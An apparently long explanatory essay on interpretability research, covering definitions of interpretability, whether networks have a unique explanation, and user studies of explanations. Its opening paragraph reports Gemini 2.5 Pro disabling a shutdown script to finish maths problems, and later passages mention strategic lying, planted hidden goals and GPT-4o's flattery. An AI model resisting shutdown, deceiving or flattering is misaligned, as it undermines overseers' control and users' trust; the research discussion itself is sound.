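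Sometimes researchers don't need to look inside a model to explain its behaviour. Google DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied.

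The team says this work is no longer mechanistic interpretability, and adds that "semantics are unimportant here". But tasks can also mislead. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now", which could do perfectly on a test and miss every strategic lie. In the Sonnet case, several other patterns stopped the model from mentioning tests without bringing out the bad behaviour. Researchers still had to work out what each pattern was doing to decide which result to believe.

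### The case for understanding

*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) uses the history of Venetian glassmaking to reply to the DeepMind team. According to Orgad and colleagues' summary, Bau argues that nobody can yet predict which techniques will lead to useful results, so some researchers should follow their curiosity. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* made the same point using the examples of Newton and Darwin, who could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world.

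The team says this may be true, and that part of the field should work this way. But it expects that too many researchers will choose such work because they enjoy it. It suggests exploring freely for about two weeks, then looking for a task that could test whether the insight is real. Darwin needed longer than that, but researchers may extend the period if they see progress.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post from 2026, objects to the baselines. Looking inside a network takes extra effort, so if researchers always compare it with methods that avoid this effort, the work that continues will be what won the comparison rather than what produced understanding. This is a real risk if every project has to beat the baselines, but a smaller one if the task itself requires understanding, as when researchers give a model a hidden goal and ask colleagues to discover it.

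Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answers several doubts about the field. Some people think networks are too complex to understand, but Potts replies that biologists are undaunted by studying systems they did not build, whereas engineers designed neural networks themselves. Others think engineering needs results and not theories, but Potts says that structural engineers need models of wind. Potts also gives examples for people who see no improvements from the research, such as a 2013 method for visualising image networks that helped its inventors build a better one.

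Potts concedes that interpretability research had not yet produced a success story in safety. When GPT-4o became extremely flattering, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, traced the causes by informal analysis, and fixed it with further training and new instructions. The Sonnet audit has since been at least a partial success.

However, Potts is inconsistent about what counts as interpretability. Potts counts informal analysis when it leads to better models, but does not count the informal analysis of GPT-4o as a success for the field. Whether interpretability research has been useful therefore depends partly on how people define it, even if they would rather talk about its uses.

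Bau and Potts also defend understanding largely for what it may eventually make possible, so they disagree with the DeepMind team mostly about how long to wait for those benefits. Boge's account of science goes further and treats understanding as the final aim. On that account, a physicist who asks what a network has learned about galaxies does not need to justify the question by a further use.

### Does naming a purpose avoid the problem?

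Some purposes can replace a definition of "interpretable". People can find out whether clerks can predict the bank's decisions, or whether deleting unit two changes any of those decisions, without defining the word.

Other purposes, such as fairness, need definitions of their own. Suppose 100 people from each of two towns apply to a bank for loans, and 60 from the first town and 40 from the second would repay. A perfect network approves exactly those people. It is fair if fairness means approving everyone who would repay, but unfair if it means approving the same share of applicants from each town. To equalise the shares, the bank would have to refuse people who would repay or approve people who would not. Replacing "interpretable" with "fair" therefore still leaves a term to define. It is progress, though, because applicants and lawmakers have reasons to prefer one definition of fairness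 to another, while few of them have reasons to prefer one definition of interpretability.

Somebody also has to choose whose purpose counts. Orgad and colleagues include both safety and better performance as goals, but note that some researchers regard safety as the only proper goal and see better performance as a danger. Measuring usefulness cannot settle this disagreement, because a method that makes models more capable would meet one side's goals and worry the other side.

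The view has most difficulty with purposes that nobody can specify in advance. An airport that buys a weapon scanner can test for the mistakes it has thought of, but it also wants to avoid mistakes that nobody has thought to test for, as happened with CLIP's misclassification of the labelled apple. Wittgenstein allowed people to draw a boundary for a special purpose, but here the purpose is to be ready for cases outside any boundary drawn so far. Researchers can test a method by planting a hidden goal in a model and checking whether the method finds it. Success is good evidence that the method can find what somebody has planted, but weaker evidence that it would find a fault that arose by accident.

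## Does a network have one correct interpretation?

The broker whose clients all had debts of about 30 wrongly thought the bank's rule was "income must be at least 40". The actual rule was the surplus rule, "income must exceed debt by at least 10". If every debt had been exactly 30, the two rules would have agreed on every case, and past decisions alone could not have shown which one matched the network.

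Checking a few more applicants would settle that. It is harder to say whether two interpretations could disagree about how a network works and still fit all the evidence, including the weights and every possible experiment.

This question matters most for mechanistic interpretability. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that each network contains a unique explanation of its behaviour, which researchers extract rather than invent. If incompatible explanations passed every test, there would be no single explanation to extract.

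The other views allow several interpretations. Erasmus and colleagues need an underlying explanation, which the weights and the input supply, but they want different interpretations of it for engineers, doctors and patients. Barbiero and colleagues ask whether a model matches a given user's way of thinking, and two users may think differently. Fleisher and Páez accept accounts that are false in places, so they can allow more than one. Stokhof expects explanations to vary with the practice, and people who would replace "interpretable" with specific purposes need only an account that serves the purpose. But on all of these views an explanation can still be wrong, as when a customer hears that she must earn 40 but only has to pay off some debt.

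### Gavagai, quus and remark 201

In 1960 the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine imagined a linguist who meets speakers of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The obvious translation is "rabbit", but *Concept Alignment* (2024) lists some of Quine's alternatives, including "undetached rabbit part" and "temporal stage of a rabbit". Wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached rabbit part, so pointing at more rabbits does not help. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate "the same", and could adjust that translation to fit either answer. Quine concluded that the linguist has no way to find out which translation is right, and that there is no fact about which one is.

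Saul Kripke raised a similar problem about rules in 1982, and *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) sets out the example. Someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", which gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All the person's past sums fit both addition and quus. The sceptic accepts that 68 + 57 is 125 but asks what fact about the person makes "plus" mean addition. If the person cites another rule, such as "count both heaps together", the sceptic can raise the same doubt about "count".

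Kripke was developing remark 201 of Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) quotes the paradox that opens the remark, that "no course of action could be determined by a rule", because every action can be made to accord with the rule. But Wittgenstein then calls this a misunderstanding. He says we can grasp a rule without interpreting it, and that this grasp shows in what we call following the rule or going against it in actual cases. Someone who has learned to add writes 125 without first choosing between readings of "plus". This fits his view that understanding is closely related to ability. He also suggests keeping the word "interpretation" for replacing one expression of a rule with another, as the bank does when it turns the arithmetic into a sentence.

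### Demichelis's argument

Demichelis draws on Quine and Wittgenstein to argue that nobody can fully explain a trained network, where a full explanation would be as unambiguous as mathematics. The argument does not draw on Kripke or Wittgenstein's remark 201.

An engineer teaches a network words by showing it thousands of labelled photographs, much as Quine's speaker points at a rabbit. Demichelis argues that Quine's problem applies to the network that recognised wolves by the snow in their photographs, because nothing in its examples separated wolves from snow.

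Demichelis then takes a regress from Wittgenstein's *The Blue Book*, similar to the one in remark 84. Every rule for using the word "cat" needs an interpretation, and that interpretation can only be another rule. Demichelis concludes that people apply words through usage rather than through rules that they could write down. Engineers trained networks on examples because nobody could write such rules. So there is no rule to find by which a network calls one animal a cat and another a dog.

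Demichelis also argues that an explanation of a network, like a map, must leave something out to be useful. Demichelis illustrates this with a story by Jorge Luis Borges in which cartographers draw a map as large as the empire it represents, and later generations find it useless. Demichelis still wants people to interpret networks, partly because these systems can discriminate against people who already suffer injustice, but expects only partial interpretations.

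The wolf example is weaker than Quine's. Wolves and snow can appear separately, so an engineer can show the network a wolf on grass and a husky in snow and find out whether it responds to the wolf or the snow. This test wouldn't work for Quine's example, because rabbits and undetached rabbit parts always appear together. The network's mistake came from poor data, and better data could have prevented it.

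The map argument shows that a short account is incomplete, but an incomplete account can still be unambiguous. For example, the rule "The bank approves an applicant if and only if her surplus is at least 10" leaves out the scores and both units, but it specifies exactly which applicants the bank approves.

### Does doubt about rules carry over to causes?

The regress concerns what it takes to apply a rule correctly. A person who reads "subtract the debt" has to know what "subtract" means, but the loan network does not read its formula. The computer changes some stored numbers into others, and an engineer can overwrite any of these numbers and see how the score changes. The score for our applicant with a surplus of 7 depends on the value in unit one, whatever "plus" means.

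Kripke thought that appealing to machines did not answer the sceptic. A real calculator is finite and can break, so its behaviour does not determine whether it is meant to compute plus or quus. Which outputs count as malfunctions depends on what the designers intended. This seems right. If the bank's computer overheated and gave our applicant a score of 3, nothing in the circuits would mark the 3 as a mistake. But we could still find out how the computer had reached 3, perhaps by tracing it to a faulty chip. Uncertainty about what a machine ought to compute therefore does not make its actual steps uncertain.

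Looking inside can also settle questions that outputs never could. Suppose another bank uses a network with two different units, shortfall = max(0, 10 − I + D) and deficit = max(0, D − I), and calculates the score as 10 − shortfall + deficit. The two networks give the same score to every possible applicant:

| Income | Debt | First bank: unit one, unit two | Other bank: shortfall, deficit | Score at both |
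|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 35 | 7, 0 | 3, 0 | 7 |
| 90 | 20 | 70, 60 | 0, 0 | 10 |
| 30 | 40 | 0, 0 | 20, 10 | 0 |

Someone who saw only the scores could not tell the networks apart, no matter how many applicants she tested, but she could do so in a minute if she had the weights.

Quine's problem does return when people name the parts. We have said that unit one stands for the applicant's surplus, but we could also say that it stands for the income she would have left if she repaid all her debt at once. The two descriptions agree in every possible case, so no experiment on the network could distinguish them. This does little harm, because both descriptions lead to the same predictions.

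Demichelis anticipates part of this reply by granting that we can see all the calculations without understanding them. Understanding a large network requires a simpler account, and several simpler accounts might fit the same calculations but describe different steps. Researchers can test whether this happens. If it does, it would support a version of Demichelis's conclusion without the argument about language.

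### Thousands of accounts of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the evidence that mechanistic researchers normally accept singles out one explanation. They borrowed the term "identifiable" from statistics, where a quantity is identifiable if the evidence allows only one value for it.

They trained a network to compute XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. The network had two layers of three units each between its inputs and output, so it was small enough for a computer to search exhaustively. They tried two common strategies for interpreting it.

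One way to interpret a network is to find a circuit, a part of the network that still gives the right answers when the rest is removed, and then work out what each unit in it does. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that made no mistakes. They then tried to interpret each unit as a logic gate, such as "both inputs are on", and accepted an interpretation if it fitted the unit's activity in every case. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 complete interpretations, for a total of 45,543.

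The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for places in the network where its steps might happen. To test a match, researchers run the network on one input, store the value at the chosen place, and insert that value while the network runs on another input. A match is perfect if the output always changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on this network and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

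Some of these differences are less serious than they seem from the totals. A unit's activity is a number, but a logic gate has only two values, so researchers have to choose a cut-off. In a similar network that the paper describes in detail, one unit counts as one gate with a cut-off of 0.151 and as another with a cut-off of 0.397. We could also apply two cut-offs to unit one of the loan network. With a cut-off just above 0, it shows whether there is any surplus, and with a cut-off of 10, it shows whether the surplus is at least 10. Both readings are correct, but they leave out different information about the number.

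Other accounts of that second network seem to differ mostly in wording. Of 56 formulas for XOR, four matched the network perfectly. One is "at least one input is on, and not both are." Another is "it is not the case that both inputs are on or neither is." They assign their steps to the same units and differ only in whether a high value means yes or no.

Differences about where a step takes place are harder to dismiss. In the same network, the step "at least one input is on" could be assigned to either of two units, and both assignments passed the test perfectly. Someone editing that step would need to know whether to change one unit, the other or both.

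Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on many networks. When they increased each layer from two units to five, the median number of accounts rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm strategy. No network had exactly one interpretation of its circuits, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one match for an algorithm. Keeping only the simplest accounts still left more than one.

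It is hard to know how this extends to large language models, which are much bigger than these networks and learn many more tasks. The number of accounts rose with network size but fell as a network learned more tasks, up to about four, presumably because it had less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. They acknowledge that their networks differ drastically from language models, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why it would.

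### Spare parts in language models

Work from 2026 suggests that this ambiguity does not disappear. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a task can have several circuits that share few parts and all reproduce the model's behaviour. The proof relies on the number of possible circuits growing enormously with the size of the model. Each circuit adds up contributions from its parts, and with so many combinations, some very different ones must reach almost the same total. If the model's answer scores clearly higher than the alternatives, the small differences between these totals do not change the answer.

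Language models also contain redundant components. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers switched off important attention heads, the parts that move information between words, and other heads compensated by contributing more. In Llama-2 7B, several pathways produced the answer at the same time.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) measured how often alternative groups of neurons can account for the same answer. In existing language models from three families, it tested every subset of the groups that a researcher would report as responsible for an answer. Smaller or different subsets were often sufficient when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less often when it was high. Whether the responsible group is unique may therefore vary from one answer to another within the same model.

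Redundant parts in a network make the word "correct" ambiguous, as a small example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows. A bank's computer might check an applicant's surplus, store the result in two places, A and B, and approve her if either holds a "pass". An engineer who blanks out B finds that A alone produces every decision correctly, and reports A as the mechanism. A colleague who blanks out A finds the same for B, and reports B. Preferring the simpler account does not help, because the two are symmetric and therefore equally simple.

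A different experiment can distinguish between these accounts. Suppose the engineer takes an applicant who should fail and writes "pass" into A. The bank approves her, but the account that mentions only B predicts a refusal, so it is wrong. Writing "pass" into B refutes the account that mentions only A in the same way. The only account left is "A and B, either of which is enough", so this system does have one correct account, though the original test could not identify it.

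This explains only some of the multiplicity in real networks. Méloux and colleagues used this stronger kind of test in their algorithm search, and several accounts still passed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also concedes that in a large network, where a spare may work only in some contexts, nobody knows in advance which experiments would distinguish the candidate accounts.

The circuit researchers find can also depend on how they search for it. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the search and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. It also discusses an earlier study in which circuits with different structures carried out the same computation. To tell whether circuits differ in function or only in structure, researchers have to compare what they do as well as which parts they contain.

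### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to track the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability research needs similar controls, and that the obvious one is a network with random weights.

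Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this control to the features that sparse autoencoders find. They trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of language models built for research, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. An AI model then read examples of text that activated a feature, wrote a description of the feature, and used the description to judge which marked words activated it. The accuracy of these judgments was meant to measure how interpretable the feature was.

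Features from the random copies scored close to features from the trained models, especially in the larger sizes. The test did measure something, because scores fell almost to chance when the researchers replaced each word's code with fresh noise every time the word appeared. A random network keeps each word's code consistent, and Heap and colleagues suggest that it preserves much of the structure already in language. A feature that responds to the word "Tuesday" can therefore be easy to describe even if the model has learned nothing about Tuesdays.

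The scores did not reflect one difference between the trained models and the random copies. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract concepts, whereas features in the random copies mostly kept responding to one word or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average score does not show that autoencoders have found what a model has learned, not that autoencoders fail to find it.

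*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the control into a statistical test. Researchers apply the same method to a trained network and to B random ones, count how many random networks score at least as well as the trained one, and calculate

p = (1 + that number) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01. A small value means that random networks rarely do as well.

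The paper tried the test on probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read some fact from a network's internal activity:

| Model | What the probe tries to read | Against guessing | Against random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Whether a film review is positive | Every layer does better | No layer is reliably better |
| BERT | Whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on | High accuracy, best in the middle layers | Only the middle layers are reliably better |
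| Pythia, 160 million parameters | Where a named place is on the map | Even the codes for the words do far better | The final layers are reliably better |

An impressive result on the film reviews can mean little, because a random network gives "terrible" the same code each time and a probe can learn that this code goes with bad reviews. The probe has then learned about the reviews, and the network has contributed only a consistent code. The control doesn't reject every result, since the result for places passed it. In that experiment the random networks kept the trained codes for words, so the comparison isolated what the later layers had added.

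These control experiments show that some popular scores cannot distinguish what training produced from what was already in the text or the architecture. People sometimes cite them as evidence that networks have no correct interpretation, but they don't test whether one exists. A random network also computes something, and a description of that computation could be perfectly accurate. A method could also pass every control and still find one of several equally good interpretations.

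### Stating the question before looking for the answer

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi and colleagues trace many of these problems to claims that go further than the evidence. They ask researchers to state exactly what quantity they want to know, how they would change the network to measure it, and which explanations they could not tell apart using the results.

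Some researchers sort claims about networks using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder" of causal questions. The lowest rung covers correlations, such as whether a pattern of activity tends to appear when a chatbot refuses a request. The middle rung covers interventions, such as whether adding the pattern makes refusals more common. The top rung covers what would have happened in a particular case, such as whether the pattern would have stopped the chatbot from answering a harmful request that it answered. Evidence from a lower rung does not establish a claim on a higher one. Even a successful intervention shows only that the pattern can cause refusals, and other pathways may cause them too. Researchers who then write about "the" refusal mechanism are claiming that there is only one, which they haven't tested.

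In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. About half the claims could be read as stronger than the method supported. The researchers attribute this more to the field's young vocabulary than to unreliable findings, since a verb such as "encodes" can describe either a correlation or a cause.

They are probably too pessimistic in saying that claims on the top rung remain largely unverifiable. An engineer can rerun the same request with one internal value changed and everything else the same, whereas a doctor cannot go back and withhold a drug from a patient who took it. Claims are harder to check when they involve a human concept, such as whether the chatbot would have refused if it had been more cautious, because someone has to decide which internal change counts as more caution.

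Joshi and colleagues cite Quine and accept part of his argument. They agree that what we can learn about a system depends on what we can do to it. For example, a magnetised iron filing looks and weighs the same as an unmagnetised one, and only a magnet reveals the difference. This limits what anyone can conclude with a given set of tools, but unlike Quine's argument, it leaves open the possibility that a better tool will settle which interpretation is correct.

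They also think the pragmatists at Google DeepMind cannot avoid the issue, because success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail in real use. DeepMind's own example of a lie detector that misses strategic lies shows how a test can fail to do this.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the relation between questions and answers precise. Researchers choose a set of questions about the network, a class of acceptable explanations, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. The error of an explanation e is then

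L(e) = the average, over all the questions q, of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

The explanation is identifiable if exactly one member of the class has the lowest error, apart from differences the researchers have agreed to ignore. If at least one explanation is correct on every question, adding questions can reduce the number of perfect explanations but never increase it.

For the loan network, the list shrinks like this:

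| Questions so far | Accounts that still answer everything correctly |
|---|---|
| Decisions for applicants with a debt of 30 | The income rule, the surplus rule, the three-branch rule and the account of both units |
| Decisions for all applicants | The surplus rule, the three-branch rule and the account of both units |
| Scores for all applicants | The three-branch rule and the account of both units |
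| Scores after an engineer deletes unit two | The account of both units |

On this approach, a network has no single correct explanation until somebody says what they want to know. After that, the best explanation depends on the network rather than on people's preferences. Several explanations may still tie for best, in which case the paper recommends that researchers report all of them.

This removes much of the conflict between pluralists and realists, who believe that each network implements one particular algorithm. Stokhof can say that the applicant and the engineer want different things, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi can say that each question has a true answer. But their claim of uniqueness requires more because, as the paper points out, a realist who wants to recover the true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out. They could also appeal to simplicity and other virtues of good explanations,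 but simplicity does not distinguish A from B in the bank with two stored results.

### When two interpretations are really one

Counting a network's interpretations requires knowing when two of them are the same. The formulas "at least one and not both" and "not (both or neither)" look different, but few people would call them rival accounts of a network.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. By this criterion, the two XOR formulas are equivalent if we may read a high value as either yes or no. The interpretations of our two banks' networks are not equivalent, because a network that calculates a shortfall and a deficit does not calculate a surplus and then subtract the excess.

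Nobody can check every possible network, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence by sampling. They start with two models and make variants of each by altering parts that do not affect how it does the task. They then compare the models' internal activity, counting two patterns as similar if a linear formula can turn one into the other. If the models work in different ways, each should resemble its own variants more than it resembles the other model. If they work in the same way, either should be equally likely to be the closer match. The equivalence score runs from 0, when the comparison always tells the models apart, to 1, when it does no better than chance.

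Sun and Toneva tested the score's accuracy on models whose workings they knew. They wrote six programs by hand that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting the list and two by counting its members. They turned each program into a neural network and made 100 variants, all at least 96 per cent accurate. Variants of the same program scored high. Different sorting programs averaged 0.43 with one another, while sorting and counting programs averaged 0.01. The score therefore reflected both small and large differences in method between networks that gave nearly the same answers.

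Sun and Toneva also tested two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. The average score was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between models from different families. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva could not confidently explain why.

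The method can show that two models share an interpretation without identifying it. Researchers could then study a small model and apply what they learn to a large one. But for the language models, Sun and Toneva made their variants by altering everything outside circuits that other researchers had already found. If other circuits also work, the variants might leave out some ways of implementing the same interpretation. Sun and Toneva accept that interpretations are not unique, because people can describe a network in more or less detail, and they designed the criterion to work despite this.

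### What would settle it

At the level of individual weights and values, a network has only one correct description. If two complete accounts predict different values for a unit in some situation, such as 7 and 9, an engineer can create the situation and read the value, so the accounts can't both be right. Different accounts can fit the evidence equally well only if they leave something out, use different words for the same thing, or haven't been tested enough. It is still an open question whether a network also has only one correct description that is short enough for people to use.

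Researchers could test this on a particular behaviour of a language model in use today. They would first agree on the level of detail, the kinds of explanation they would accept and the amount of error they would tolerate. Several teams would then explain the behaviour independently. For each pair of explanations, the researchers would look for a change to the model whose effects the two predict differently, make that change, and discard any explanation that predicted wrongly. They would run the same procedure on random networks to check that it did not produce equally convincing explanations there. Finally, they would use a criterion such as Sun and Toneva's to check whether any of the remaining explanations differed only in wording.

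If only one explanation survived testing for each of many behaviours in many models, Ayonrinde and Jaburi would have good evidence for uniqueness at that level of detail. If several survived that described different steps, and nobody could find an experiment to separate them, the claim would be doubtful, although a better experiment might still separate them. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* proves that several circuits can reproduce the same behaviour, but not that they would all pass every intervention on the model's internal steps. A proof that several explanations short enough to be useful would pass every such intervention would show that Ayonrinde and Jaburi are wrong about uniqueness.

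## Does a person who has an explanation understand the model?

Even if researchers agreed on one correct account of how a network works, a person given that account might not understand the network. She could be like the clerk who can recite the arithmetic behind any refusal but has no advice to offer. Experiments can show how often this happens, though the answer depends on how researchers measure understanding.

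### Five measures

Most studies use one or more of five measures, and each suits some of the six views better than others.

| Measure | Example from the loan network | View it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting outputs | Will the bank approve someone who earns 50 and owes 45? | Interpretability is a testable property |
| Predicting the effect of a change | Would a pay rise of 2 get our applicant a loan? What would deleting unit two do to the scores? | Understanding comes first (changes to the applicant); explanations are inside the network (changes to its parts) |
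| Spotting the model's errors | Which approved applicant will probably not repay? | Purposes should replace the definition |
| Doing a task better afterwards | Does the applicant get a loan next time? | Purposes again, and Wittgenstein's idea of being able to go on |
| Rating one's own understanding | How well do you understand the refusal, from 1 to 7? | None |

Researchers call the first measure forward simulation. The second usually takes the form of counterfactual simulation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes this as predicting the model's behaviour on an altered input after seeing the original input, the output and an explanation.

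Erasmus and colleagues hold that an applicant with the full arithmetic has an explanation even if she fails all of these tests. None of the other views treats a feeling of understanding as enough, but many studies rely on people's ratings of their own understanding because these are easy to collect.

### Overrating one's own understanding

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a 2002 study in which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested how well people judge their own understanding of everyday devices. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them worked. Later they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation.

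People rated their understanding lower after trying to write an explanation. Psychologists call their initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as national capitals, for film plots, or for procedures such as cooking pasta.

One possible reason is that people mistake knowing how to use a device for knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a speaker wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. People who use a chatbot every day could easily make the same mistake about it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that the illusion of understanding may grow as AI makes answers easier to get, because people may believe they know whatever they can quickly look up.

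Rozenblit and Keil's participants thought they had an explanation but found that they did not. To learn whether people can have an explanation and still not understand, researchers have to give them one and then test their understanding.

### Do explanations help people predict a model?

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran the first tests designed to isolate the effect of explanations on prediction. They recruited 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and collected 2,166 predictions about two kinds of neural network. One judged whether excerpts from film reviews were positive, and the other used census-style records to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

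In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the same new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted what the model would do with an altered version of an input, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. The models were wrong in half the cases, so students could not succeed just by giving the right answer.

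Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation, and only two clearly helped. On the income records, LIME raised accuracy by 11 percentage points from an average of 71 per cent, with a margin of error of about 9 points. Prototype explanations, which show a similar known example, raised accuracy on the counterfactual test by 10 points from 63 per cent, again with a margin of about 9. No method clearly helped with the film reviews.

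Even these two results are uncertain, because the paper makes 20 such comparisons and chance alone would produce about one apparent success if no method worked. The margins of error are also wide, so some of the other methods may have helped without the test detecting it.

A true explanation may not help a person predict what a model will do. In one case, a model judged a review positive, and one method explained this with a single word from the review, "bittersweet". Students were asked to predict the model's judgment of an altered version that said "teary" instead. The explanation covered only reviews containing "bittersweet", so they could not use it to make this prediction. Students saw explanations of various kinds for this case, and only 7 of their 13 answers were correct.

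Students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the model had reached its output. Higher ratings did not reliably go with better predictions. For the film reviews, the difference in accuracy between an explanation rated 4 and one rated 5 was somewhere between a loss of 3 points and a gain of 5. On the income records, a combination of all the methods received the second-highest rating but improved accuracy by only 0.3 points.

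### Do people who can see inside a model catch its mistakes?

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues avoided the problem of bad explanations by using models that people could read in full. In four experiments, a total of 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups. Two groups had a model that used two features of an apartment (bathrooms and floor area), and two had a model that used eight. For each model, one group saw the weights and the other saw a black box. The fifth group had no model. All four versions gave the same estimates for ordinary apartments, so any difference between those four groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

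People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were clearly the best at predicting its estimates, so they understood it best by the first of the five measures. But they followed its estimates no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box followed theirs, although everyone with a model would have done better, on average, by copying its estimates.

The last two apartments had unusually many bathrooms for one-bedroom apartments. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it badly overvalued both apartments. On an invented apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the model's inflated estimate than people with a black box did. On a real apartment with two bathrooms, people who saw the weights made larger errors than those who did not. People with no model did best. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled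 down to typical American levels, gave similar results.

The likely cause was information overload. When the researchers added a note saying that an apartment was unusual, the difference between the clear and black-box groups essentially disappeared. People also corrected the clear model better in another experiment, where they made their own estimates before seeing it.

Anyone who knows that the model adds $350,000 for each bathroom can work out that it will overvalue a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The participants had this information on the screen, and a short note was enough to get them to use it. They lacked the habit of asking when the rule would go wrong, and a fuller account of the model would not have given them that habit. The group that saw all eight weights had the most to read, yet it did worst at predicting the model's estimates and made the largest errors on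 ordinary apartments.

Explanations of single outputs can have a similar effect. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues with more than 1,500 participants. People were more likely to accept a recommendation that came with an explanation, even when the recommendation was wrong.

### Feeling and performance in recent studies

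Language models can now explain their own answers in fluent prose, which makes it more important to distinguish people's sense that they understand a model from their measured understanding of it. Hong and Roth (2026) measured both in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* Their 28 participants saw a yes-or-no question and the answer from GPT-4, a 2023 model, and predicted its answer to a related question. They did this first without the model's explanation and then with it.

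Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a 5-point scale, and accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. Hong and Roth describe the gain in accuracy as modest, but on 700 questions a difference of two points could easily be chance. Part of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the questions a second time.

Participants' comments suggest that they predicted the model's answers well when the explanation stated a criterion that also applied to the new question, and badly when it was persuasive but irrelevant. In one case, the explanation had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this as a sign that the model would also classify police work as dangerous. Some participants changed a correct prediction to a wrong one after reading such details.

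*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) tested whether people notice when an explanation is empty. Participants had to choose the best age to start claiming Social Security, the American state pension. One group received no explanations, another received "placebic" ones with no useful content, and a third received explanations they could act on. The third group did significantly better than the others on objective tests of learning, but participants rated the empty explanations just as satisfying as the useful ones.

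People can even give lower ratings to the kind of explanation they need. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants made loan decisions with help from an AI system. Those who received counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for a different outcome, reported understanding their explanations less well than those who received lists of important features did. Yet our refused applicant needs to know what would have to change, and she could not learn that from a list that gives income and debt equal importance.

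These results make it hard to interpret studies that report only ratings. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), for example, adding text written by a language model to charts about an AI system's decisions significantly raised people's ratings of their understanding and trust. The text may have taught them something, but uninformative text might have raised the ratings too.

Telling people what an explanation leaves out may be a partial remedy. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) tested a conversational tool that tells readers when an explanation cannot answer their question and points them to information that can. Readers did not find the explanations significantly easier to understand, but they consistently found the tool more useful than a statement of the explanation's limits alone. The researchers suspect that the statement alone mainly made people notice what was missing.

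### Reading a model's reasoning

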